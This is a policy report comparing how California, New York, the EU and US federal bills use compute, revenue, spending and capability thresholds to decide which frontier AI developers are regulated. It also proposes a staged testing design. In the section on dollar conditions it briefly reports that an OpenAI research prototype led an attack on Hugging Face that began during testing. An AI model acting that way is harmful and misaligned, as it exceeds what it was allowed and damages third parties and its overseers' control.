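### California's doubts about company size

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, concluded that generic thresholds based on developer size seem "generally undesirable". Such thresholds can miss small companies with influential models, such as DeepSeek, the report's example. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by number of employees. Size thresholds can also cover a huge company in another industry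 that is only experimenting with AI.

The Californian experts object to ordinary measures such as staff numbers, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest spending on AI, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. Spending on AI would be low at a supermarket chain and high at an AI company with 500 employees. But a spending threshold could still miss efficient developers. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3 would have cost about $4.6 million. A threshold of $1 billion a year would cover such a developer only if it spent far more on staff, experiments and other models.

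Spending is also harder to check than revenue. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company treats it in its accounts. A developer that uses a $4 billion data centre half for training and half for serving customers would have to decide how much of the cost to report.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that suits the rule's purpose. Revenue or staff numbers suit rules that spare start-ups from paperwork, test results suit rules to prevent misuse, and user numbers suit rules about harms from wide adoption. They would then check when the measure becomes available, whether people agree on how to calculate it, and whether outsiders can verify it. A rule about choosing training data can't depend on user numbers, because nobody knows them until after release.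 They also warn against letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them, because an earlier New York AI policy showed that many may then do nothing.

The report also advises against using compute alone, and would keep it as a cheap initial filter, much as Heim and Koessler would.

### The case for regulating uses alone

A third school would regulate how people use AI instead of regulating its developers. Its supporters argue that developers can then experiment without licences or detailed technical standards. One office may use a model to summarise meetings while another uses the same model to screen job applicants, and only the second use needs rules against discrimination. Ziosi and colleagues found that capability tests provide little information about risks of that kind.

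Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that regulating uses can burden developers just as much, because customers facing high compliance costs buy less AI. They cite the EU's AI Act and the state bills that followed it, and their main example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill. They add that many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal.

Rules on use work well when the user is a bank or a hospital that can be inspected and fined. They do little to stop a terrorist, who is already breaking much more serious laws, and nothing to prevent an accident inside the developer's own data centre. A government can have both kinds of rule. For example, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic risk but let them keep regulating how people use AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

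### The triggers compared

Under California's SB 53, a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The revenue condition determines only which frontier developers have the heavier duties. New York's law follows the same pattern, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

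New York started with a different rule. A 2025 State Senate version of the RAISE bill combined 10^26 operations with a computing cost of over $100 million. It also counted any model distilled from such a model, which addressed the problem that distillation poses for compute thresholds.

New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's legal overview for developers. Trahan's office describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as closely related to the other two state laws.

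The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines both of its main conditions in terms of money. Two other bills each use a single measure. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing of any model above 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill would have the Commerce Department set capability thresholds, and developers of models above them would have to report dangerous activity within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

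| Rule | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Over 10^26 operations and at least $100 million in training cost | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 operations; for large developers, also over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 2025 bill: over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, or distilled from such a model. Law: revenue condition for large developers only | In force from January 2027 |
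| SB 315 (Illinois) | Closely related to the California and New York laws | Enacted; audits from 2028 |
| AI Act (EU) | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation under Annex XIII | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing power and at least $500 million in revenue from the system the year before | House bill |
| Anthropic's June framework | Over 10^25 FLOP, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Company proposal |
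| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Over 10^26 operations, with two higher levels based on revenue and AI spending | House bill, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | "Advanced AI models" | Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | "Advanced AI" | Discussion draft |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Over 10^26 operations | Senate bill |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Capability thresholds set by the Commerce Department | House bill |

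Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists what the European Commission can consider when deciding whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. As Bommasani and colleagues summarise it, the list includes the number of parameters, the amount of data, the cost, time and energy of training, test results, and the model's reach. One sign of reach is having at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that doesn't meet the numerical thresholds. The criteria let officials respond to a model they didn't anticipate, but a developer can't tell in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

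The July text of the FRONTIER Act adds duties in steps. A developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents. A "large" developer, which over three years has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI, must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an annual audit. Once a developer reaches $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside organisation must assess it continuously.

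The "and" in the upper levels leaves a gap, because a company that raised $3 billion from investors and spent it all on research before selling anything would not count as large. Anthropic's "or" would cover that company if it spent more than $1 billion a year and trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

These bills are still changing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Hashim and colleagues' December comparison describes the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three main proposals. The MONITOR Act is stricter because it would require developers to get approval before release. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

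### Gaps in the dollar conditions

The amount of compute a cost threshold allows changes with prices. At the assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so any model above SB 1047's compute threshold would also have met its $100 million cost condition. If the rent fell to $1, the same run would cost $70 million and be exempt, and the effective threshold would rise to 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The sponsors added the cost condition to keep cheaper computing from bringing in ordinary models. But the condition could also exempt a model that is just as dangerous as one trained at higher prices.

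Revenue conditions depend on past sales. Under SB 53, a start-up whose sales jumped from almost nothing to $600 million in 2027 would not count as a large developer until 2028. The FRONTIER Act's July text requires a new calculation every month. Both count affiliates' revenue, so a company can't escape the rules by putting its model in a subsidiary that earns nothing.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a bigger problem with timing. It covers a company only if the company earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year and offers it to others. If officials applied this to each model separately, a model released in July 2026 could not be covered before 2027, and OpenAI's research prototype, which led the attack on Hugging Face, would never be covered. Officials could avoid this by treating a whole product such as ChatGPT as the technology, but the bill should say so. The bill also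 excludes incidents during "structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

### Three invented cases

The first developer is a large company that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The company earns $10 billion a year, nearly all of it from AI products, and has spent $15 billion on AI in three years. The second is a start-up with $20 million in revenue. Its model took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train but scores as well as the best models on cyber tests. The third is a research laboratory that has no revenue, spends $100 million a year and publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the three training runs cost about $420 million, $11 million and $28 million.

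| Rule | Large company | Start-up | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, with the heavier duties | No | No |
| RAISE Act, 2025 bill | Yes | Only if distilled from a frontier model | Only if distilled from a frontier model |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only if the Commission designates it | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, once the system has earned enough | No | No |
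| Anthropic's June framework | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, at the highest level | No | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | No | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably | Yes, if its scores meet the threshold | Depends on its test results |

This table omits the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals because it is unclear whether "advanced" refers to compute or capability, and so whether the term covers the start-up's model.

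Every rule covers the large company because it exceeds every threshold. Rules that require a minimum amount of compute don't cover the start-up, even though its model may be as useful to a criminal as the large company's. Only a rule that includes a capability condition or gives officials discretion can cover the start-up. Officials would first have to know about the model, and a start-up has little reason to publish a test result that would bring it under regulation.

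The laboratory trained its model with more than 10^25 operations but fewer than 10^26, so the EU covers it and the American compute thresholds don't. Anthropic's framework also uses 10^25, but it doesn't cover the laboratory because developers must also earn or spend enough, and the laboratory does neither. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes it for three separate reasons: the model cost too little, the laboratory earns nothing, and the bill exempts purely academic and non-commercial use. Even if the Act applied, a duty to be able to shut the model down would achieve little, because thousands of people have already downloaded the weights.

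If the laboratory's next model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $280 million, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would now cover the laboratory, but only with their lighter duties. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require full government testing, as it would for the large company. Anthropic's framework would still exclude the laboratory unless its yearly spending passed $1 billion, and the AI Kill Switch Act would exclude it however much it spent.

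Open-weight models arguably need a lower threshold than hosted ones, but none of the numerical American triggers in the table is lower for them. A revenue condition also favours developers that give their models away.

### A staged design

A regulator could avoid many of these gaps by using each measure at a different point instead of combining them into a single test.

The rule would first filter models by training compute. Developers would notify the regulator before training a model above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^24 if the model is open-weight. Models trained mainly on biological data would need their own, lower threshold. As in the EU, a scientific panel could also refer models below these thresholds to the regulator if they did unexpectedly well on public tests or turned up in a criminal investigation.

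Every model covered by either route would undergo quick capability tests, such as virology exams and short cyber tasks. A model that clearly fell below the thresholds could go on sale with no further duties. The rest would undergo detailed tests, such as simulated network attacks and trials with human volunteers.

If the detailed tests showed a dangerous capability, or couldn't rule one out, the developer would need safeguards for that field, and evaluators would test how well they held. A developer that wanted its system to act without human approval would also have to show that the system was dependable at that kind of work. Developers of chatbots that only answered questions would be exempt from this last requirement.

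Company size would affect paperwork and fees, but not whether a model needed testing or safeguards. The large company would publish a safety framework and pay for audits of its management. The start-up would do neither, but once someone referred its model, it would have to protect the model's cyber abilities, for instance by giving full access only to vetted security firms. The laboratory would put its model through the quick tests before publishing the weights. If the model did badly on the dangerous tasks even after testers had fine-tuned it for them, the laboratory could publish. Otherwise it would have to keep the weights private until further tests cleared them.

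### What the stages would cost

The order of the stages matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 60 models a year pass the 10^25 filter, and another 40 come in because they are open-weight models above 10^24 or because someone referred them.

| Stage | Models a year | Cost per model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking reported compute | 60 | $20,000 | $1.2 million |
| Quick tests | 100 | $100,000 | $10 million |
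| Detailed tests | 20 | $2 million | $40 million |
| Safeguard tests and dependability trials | 8 | $5 million | $40 million |
| All stages | | | $91.2 million |

Giving all 100 models the detailed tests would cost $200 million instead of $40 million. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, $300 million over three years. That $100 million a year would barely pay for the staged design. If the quick tests cleared fewer models and 40 needed detailed testing, the total would rise to about $131 million and exceed the budget. This is likely as models improve.

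Staff and tools may be a tighter limit than money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a scheme requiring models to be assessed would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The scheme relies on private assessors, who would have to build their field from scratch. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government might do the work faster and more independently. The staged design would need assessors for many more than five developers, but most of those developers would need only the quick tests.

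### Does this protect the largest firms?

Fixed costs are much harder on small companies. Assessing a model through all four stages would cost about $7.1 million, which is 0.07% of the large company's annual revenue and 36% of the start-up's. If every developer had to pay for its own assessments, the start-up might have to sell itself to a larger rival, which would reduce competition without making the model any safer.

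The usual solution is to apply the rule only to companies with high revenue. An expert interviewed by TechTarget called the AI Kill Switch Act's $500 million threshold "very, very high" and expected few companies to reach it. At that level, $7.1 million is 1.4% of revenue. Exempting companies below that threshold from audits of management and published safety plans is sensible, since these matter less at a company of 30 people.

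Exempting small firms from safeguards is harder to defend, because attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. A levy based on revenue would be better. If all covered developers had combined revenue of $100 billion and split the $91.2 million in proportion to revenue, the start-up would pay about $18,000 a year. Anthropic's framework mentions pooled funding of evaluators, mainly to keep them independent of the companies they assess. The same fund could also divide the costs by revenue.

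A levy wouldn't cover safeguards, so the start-up would still have to pay for filters, monitoring and people to investigate suspicious accounts. It would also lose sales while it waited for test results. It could sell its model through a larger company that already has these systems, but then it would depend on a competitor. The design would therefore still favour large firms to some extent. The regulator could limit the harm to the start-up by restricting only the model's dangerous abilities and letting it sell the rest.

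### Small dangerous models

The opposite objection is that a staged design starts with compute, so it will miss dangerous models trained with little of it. The lower filter for open weights would have caught DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but not a model at 5 × 10^23. The quick tests would be affordable even with a lower filter. At $100,000 each, testing the 201 or more models known to have passed 10^23 FLOP by mid-2025 would have cost about $20 million, but it would also have burdened many university groups and small firms whose models could do nothing dangerous.

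Referrals can catch some of the rest, but only after someone has noticed the model. That may be soon enough for the start-up, which can add safeguards on its own servers the same day, but it is too late for a model whose weights are already public.

Foreign developers are a larger gap. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American or European regulator can't make them delay a release for testing. The regulator can test a model as soon as it is released, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, and warn hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers about what it can do. It can also forbid domestic cloud companies to host a dangerous model without safeguards, though this wouldn't affect people who run the model on their own machines.

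## Revising thresholds as the technology changes

A compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Companies spend more on training every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute, so a dangerous model is increasingly likely to fall below the threshold.

### More models above the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They first projected the world's total AI compute, using two estimates of its annual growth: 3.4 times, from an existing forecast, and 6.3 times, based on past growth in training compute. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced an estimate of 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training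 released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

They divided the compute among large and small models according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of all training compute. Their program drew models at random until it had used up the compute available for each size, and they ran it 1,000 times. The table gives the median results, with the 90% range in brackets.

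| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The median forecast for the number of models above 10^26 at the end of 2028 is about the same as the one for models above 10^25 at the end of 2026. Raising the EU threshold tenfold would therefore gain the regulator about two years. Epoch AI's own forecast is for 235 notable models above 10^26 by 2030, with 61 in its slow scenario and 528 in its fast one.

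Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens this evidence. Epoch AI's later count of 33 to 55 models in mid-2025 is a better check, and it fits the forecast of 32 to 64 for the end of that year.

Counting has become harder since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers increasingly withhold the size of their models and training data. It also finds that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, and that the compute behind them has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Both findings suggest that the forecast may be too high. But Kumar and Manning relied on a database of notable models, which leaves out obscure ones.

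In October 2026 the European Commission was already reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to the news site Arab48. The Commission prefers to check compliance through technical talks with each developer before turning to formal demands or fines, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Such talks take specialists' time, and Kumar and Manning's medians imply roughly 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 alone.

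### Dangerous models below the threshold

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, an ability that originally took 10^25 FLOP would take 3.7 × 10^23 (10^25 / 3³), so a model could have it and still be far below the EU threshold.

The rate is very uncertain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The next table shows how much the choice of rate matters, with 10 times a year as a middle case.

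| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 1 year |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 7 months |

After three years, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 8,000. The highest estimate is hard to believe as a long-term rate, since a single A100 chip at full speed could perform 4.6 × 10^19 operations in under two days.

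Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling can depend heavily on which models are compared. DeepSeek-V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o and took about a twelfth as much compute, so if the two models were equally capable, the compute needed was falling by a factor of about 65 a year. But DeepSeek-V3 also took about a sixth as much compute as the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, which implies a factor of only about 3 a year, or somewhat more if we allow for DeepSeek-V3 being the better model. The compute figure for GPT-4o is also a rough estimate, and halving it would cut the first rate from 65 to about 20.

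*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares many models instead of one pair. It puts benchmarks on a common scale, finds the first model to reach a given level, and then looks for later models that reached it with less compute. This reduces the effect of some chance differences between models, but a new low in compute may still reflect one unusually efficient developer more than progress across the industry.

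A regulator can act without knowing the exact rate. Even at the lowest estimate, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth of that about two years later. A regulator would have to lower a compute threshold by at least two-thirds every year to keep covering the same ability.

Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, warns that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could eventually train a dangerous model. Barnett therefore thinks a lasting halt would also require restricting research that makes training more efficient. Such restrictions might be necessary for a treaty, but they are out of proportion for a filter that only selects models for testing. Much of the same research makes harmless AI cheaper, and inspectors would find it harder to check what researchers are working on than to find a data centre.

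### Ability that training compute doesn't measure

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that most rules for advanced AI assumed that progress came from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. Caputo cited reports that the latest large runs had disappointed several companies. Training text was also limited. The world had an estimated 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already used around 15 trillion.

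Pre-training kept growing. Grok-3, which had the largest known training run of its time, came out a month after Caputo's paper. But Caputo was right that capability would increasingly come from sources other than pre-training, which makes total training compute a weaker guide to capability.

Longer reasoning takes little compute for someone who needs only a few answers. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so generating a token takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations. An answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 7.4 × 10^15 operations, and a million such answers would take only 0.2% of the compute used to train the model. The extra compute matters to a company with hundreds of millions of users, but it would hardly slow down a terrorist group with a few hundred questions.

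Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or tries repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, and the saving would differ between tasks. More attempts help most when the user can recognise a correct answer, for example by testing whether a program breaks into a system. They help less in laboratory work, where each attempt may take weeks.

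A model's total training compute also doesn't show what its developer used reinforcement learning for. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), which Erben, Negele and colleagues wrote for the European Commission's research centre, cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 after pre-training. The EU counts this compute, but Erben and colleagues note that compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks much better than its performance on any one of them. Two models with the same total could therefore differ greatly at hacking if only one had been trained on hacking problems. A regulator could ask developers to report which skills they trained with reinforcement learning, and test those first.

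Developers can also combine models. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes an experiment in which six freely available models, working together, beat GPT-4o on an automated comparison of chat answers. Good chat answers are weak evidence of dangerous ability, but the result is a reason to test the combined system as well as its parts.

### Rules for running models

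None of the three compute regimes that Ansari compares imposes any duties on inference. As an alternative, Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring how people run models, verifying what they run and enforcing limits. For example, cloud companies could check the identity of customers who buy large amounts of inference, or monitors could read a model's written reasoning for signs of misuse.

For fifteen of the twenty mechanisms, the necessary technology is already in commercial use. The ratings cover only whether the technology exists, not whether it would work as regulation. Ansari judges none of the mechanisms adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, although controls on the platform around it may survive. The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement. A second expert rated seven of the mechanisms and gave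 five of them the same rating.

Identity checks are harder for inference than for training. A cloud company has few customers who rent thousands of chips for months, but it may handle millions of small requests a day, many of them sent by programs. An attacker can divide a large job among several accounts. Reading the requests would also intrude on ordinary users' privacy far more than counting chips does.

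Such controls suit models that companies host. For an open-weight model, the regulator's best opportunity is before release, when testers can give the model as much inference compute as a serious attacker could afford.

Spreading training over many sites mainly makes a compute threshold harder to enforce, since the total number of operations still counts. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds from simulations that large training runs across many small sites are becoming feasible, and recommends requiring owners to register clusters based on memory as well as speed. Barnett adds that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though skilled developers might disguise it. Distributed training is less of a problem for a regulator that relies on invoices and staff testimony than for a treaty body looking for hidden data centres.

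### Why capability tests age

Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but they also become outdated. The best models went from solving none of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level cyber tasks to solving about 70% of them in roughly a year. Once every leading model solves nearly all the tasks, the test can still show that a model is above an old threshold, but not which models are much more dangerous than the rest.

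People also publish test questions and solutions online, and developers may then unintentionally train new models on them. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a certain kind of task but has seen the answers to 30% of the test. It would score 58% (30% + 70% × 40%). A regulator who responded by raising the threshold from 40% to 60% would then clear a model that could solve 55% without having seen any answers.

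Testers can detect this by keeping some tasks secret. If a model scores 58% on the published tasks and 40% on equally difficult secret ones, testers should trust the lower score. But each use of the secret tasks risks exposing them, so somebody has to keep writing new ones.

A new test also needs a new threshold. To set it, testers could give the old and new tests to the same group of models. If the old threshold was 40%, and models that score 40% on the old test typically score 25% on the new one, the new threshold would be 25%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a similar idea to many tests at once by putting them on a common scale. These comparisons work only if the tests measure the same skill. A general scale could hide a model's excellence at virology if the model is mediocre at most other things.

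### Who changes the threshold, and how fast

Legislators can write a threshold into the law, let an agency change it, schedule regular reviews or tie it to the best models of the time.

| Method | Speed | Legal certainty | Openness to lobbying | A model whose status changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in statute | Usually many months | High | Strong when a bill is open, but mostly public | The new law can include a transition period |
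| Agency power to amend | A few months, if the agency acts | Moderate | Constant, and less visible | The agency can allow time to comply |
| Scheduled review | Depends on the interval and on who must approve the change | Fairly high, since the date is known | Strongest before each review | Changes can start on a fixed date |
| Threshold that moves with the frontier | Automatic | Low, unless fixed for a set period | Mostly over definitions and measurements | A model can drop out because a rival improved |

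The EU's recent amendment to the AI Act shows how long changing a statute can take. According to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that it entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, compute more than doubles in that time.

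The Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 compute threshold without a new statute. Article 51, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. They can extend that period by another three months.

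The Commission has moved much more slowly than the procedure allows. In July 2025 it planned to brief EU governments that September on updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). In February 2026 its list of priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same list gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, although better criteria could help the Commission identify dangerous models below the threshold. By April, Bertuzzi reported, it still had not committed to changing the threshold, which remains at 10^25.

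In the EU, France and Germany lobbied for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported an update. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 in mid-2025, 23 of the 25 models with compute estimates on Epoch AI's list would have fallen below it, including both models from Mistral, the only EU developer on the list. The proposal may still be right, but the Commission should publish its reasons and the number of models affected.

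California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to update them. The legislature still has to pass any change. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year for the EU, where the Commission could act on the results itself.

A regulator also has to decide what happens to models already in use. If the threshold falls, developers of newly covered models need time to comply. The AI Act gives a transition period to models released before its duties for general-purpose models began. For a new model, the fairest rule would apply the threshold in force when training started, because the developer could not have planned for a later one. But this rule shouldn't exempt a model that turns out to be dangerous.

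### Thresholds that follow the best models

The Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model widely deployed for at least 12 months. Brundage and colleagues use a similar definition, which covers models and systems no more than a year behind the best.

Suppose the best model scored 60 on a general index a year ago and the best today scores 80. A new model that scores 65 counts as frontier. If the threshold rises to 80 next year, that model no longer counts, although its capabilities haven't changed. Brundage and colleagues point out that the definition also depends on the pace of progress. If progress stalled at 80, few models would count a year later, however dangerous models with that score might be. They also note that a model trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly overall.

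Compute thresholds can move in the same way. Kumar and Manning considered covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, though the 90% ranges ran from 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing much more easily with this moving threshold than with a fixed one.

Developers would find it harder to plan because the threshold depends on what their competitors do. If the largest run rose from 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, and a model at 10^26 would immediately cease to be covered. Kumar and Manning describe a version that reduces this problem, in which the regulator would set the threshold based on the largest model at the start of a three-month period and keep it fixed until the period ended. A company could still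 exempt its smaller models from regulation by training one enormous model.

### Old dangers under a rising threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use compute only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but limited staff and society's growing ability to cope are reasons to raise it. For example, a model that finds software flaws does less damage after defenders have fixed those flaws.

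Compute thresholds are difficult to keep current because a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would be as capable as one trained with 1.35 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023. That is 27 times the compute used in the largest known training run of 2023, yet the 2026 model would fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Such a model might be able to help someone attack a hospital even if it seems ordinary compared with its newest competitors.

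A threshold that rises with the frontier widens this gap. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, exactly at the threshold. Each year, the threshold then rises by a factor of 3.3 to match the growth of the largest runs, while the compute needed for the ability falls by a factor of three.

| Years later | Moving threshold | Compute needed for the ability | Gap |
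|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | None |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10 times |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 100 times |
| 3 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 1,000 times |

Keeping the threshold at 10^26 would reduce the gap after three years to a factor of 27, but it would still miss the model and cover many more others.

A regulator could instead use the moving threshold only to look for new dangers, and keep a fixed capability test for each known danger. Models near the frontier would get broad, expensive testing, because nobody knows what they can do. Any smaller model that scored above the limit on a fixed test would need the same safeguards as the first model to do so, even if many better models had appeared since.

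This division of work makes sense because finding a new danger takes specialists, while checking for a known one can become routine. If testing cost $10,000 per model, running an existing cyber range on 500 smaller models a year would cost $5 million. The regulator could require developers to run the test before releasing any model above a low compute threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, and repeat some of the tests itself. It would also have to lower that threshold as training became more efficient, or models with the known dangers would eventually fall below it too.

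A study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks. This could help distinguish a capable model with good safeguards from one without them. But safety benchmarks are still at an early stage, so for now a developer whose model scores well should still have to let experts try to break its safeguards.

Fixed tests shouldn't be permanent. If defenders have repaired the flaws that a test represents, or if anyone can already download a model with the same ability, restricting one more model may achieve little. The regulator should then drop the restriction openly, but only after checking what attackers can still do, because an ability can become common long before hospitals and laboratories can defend against it.
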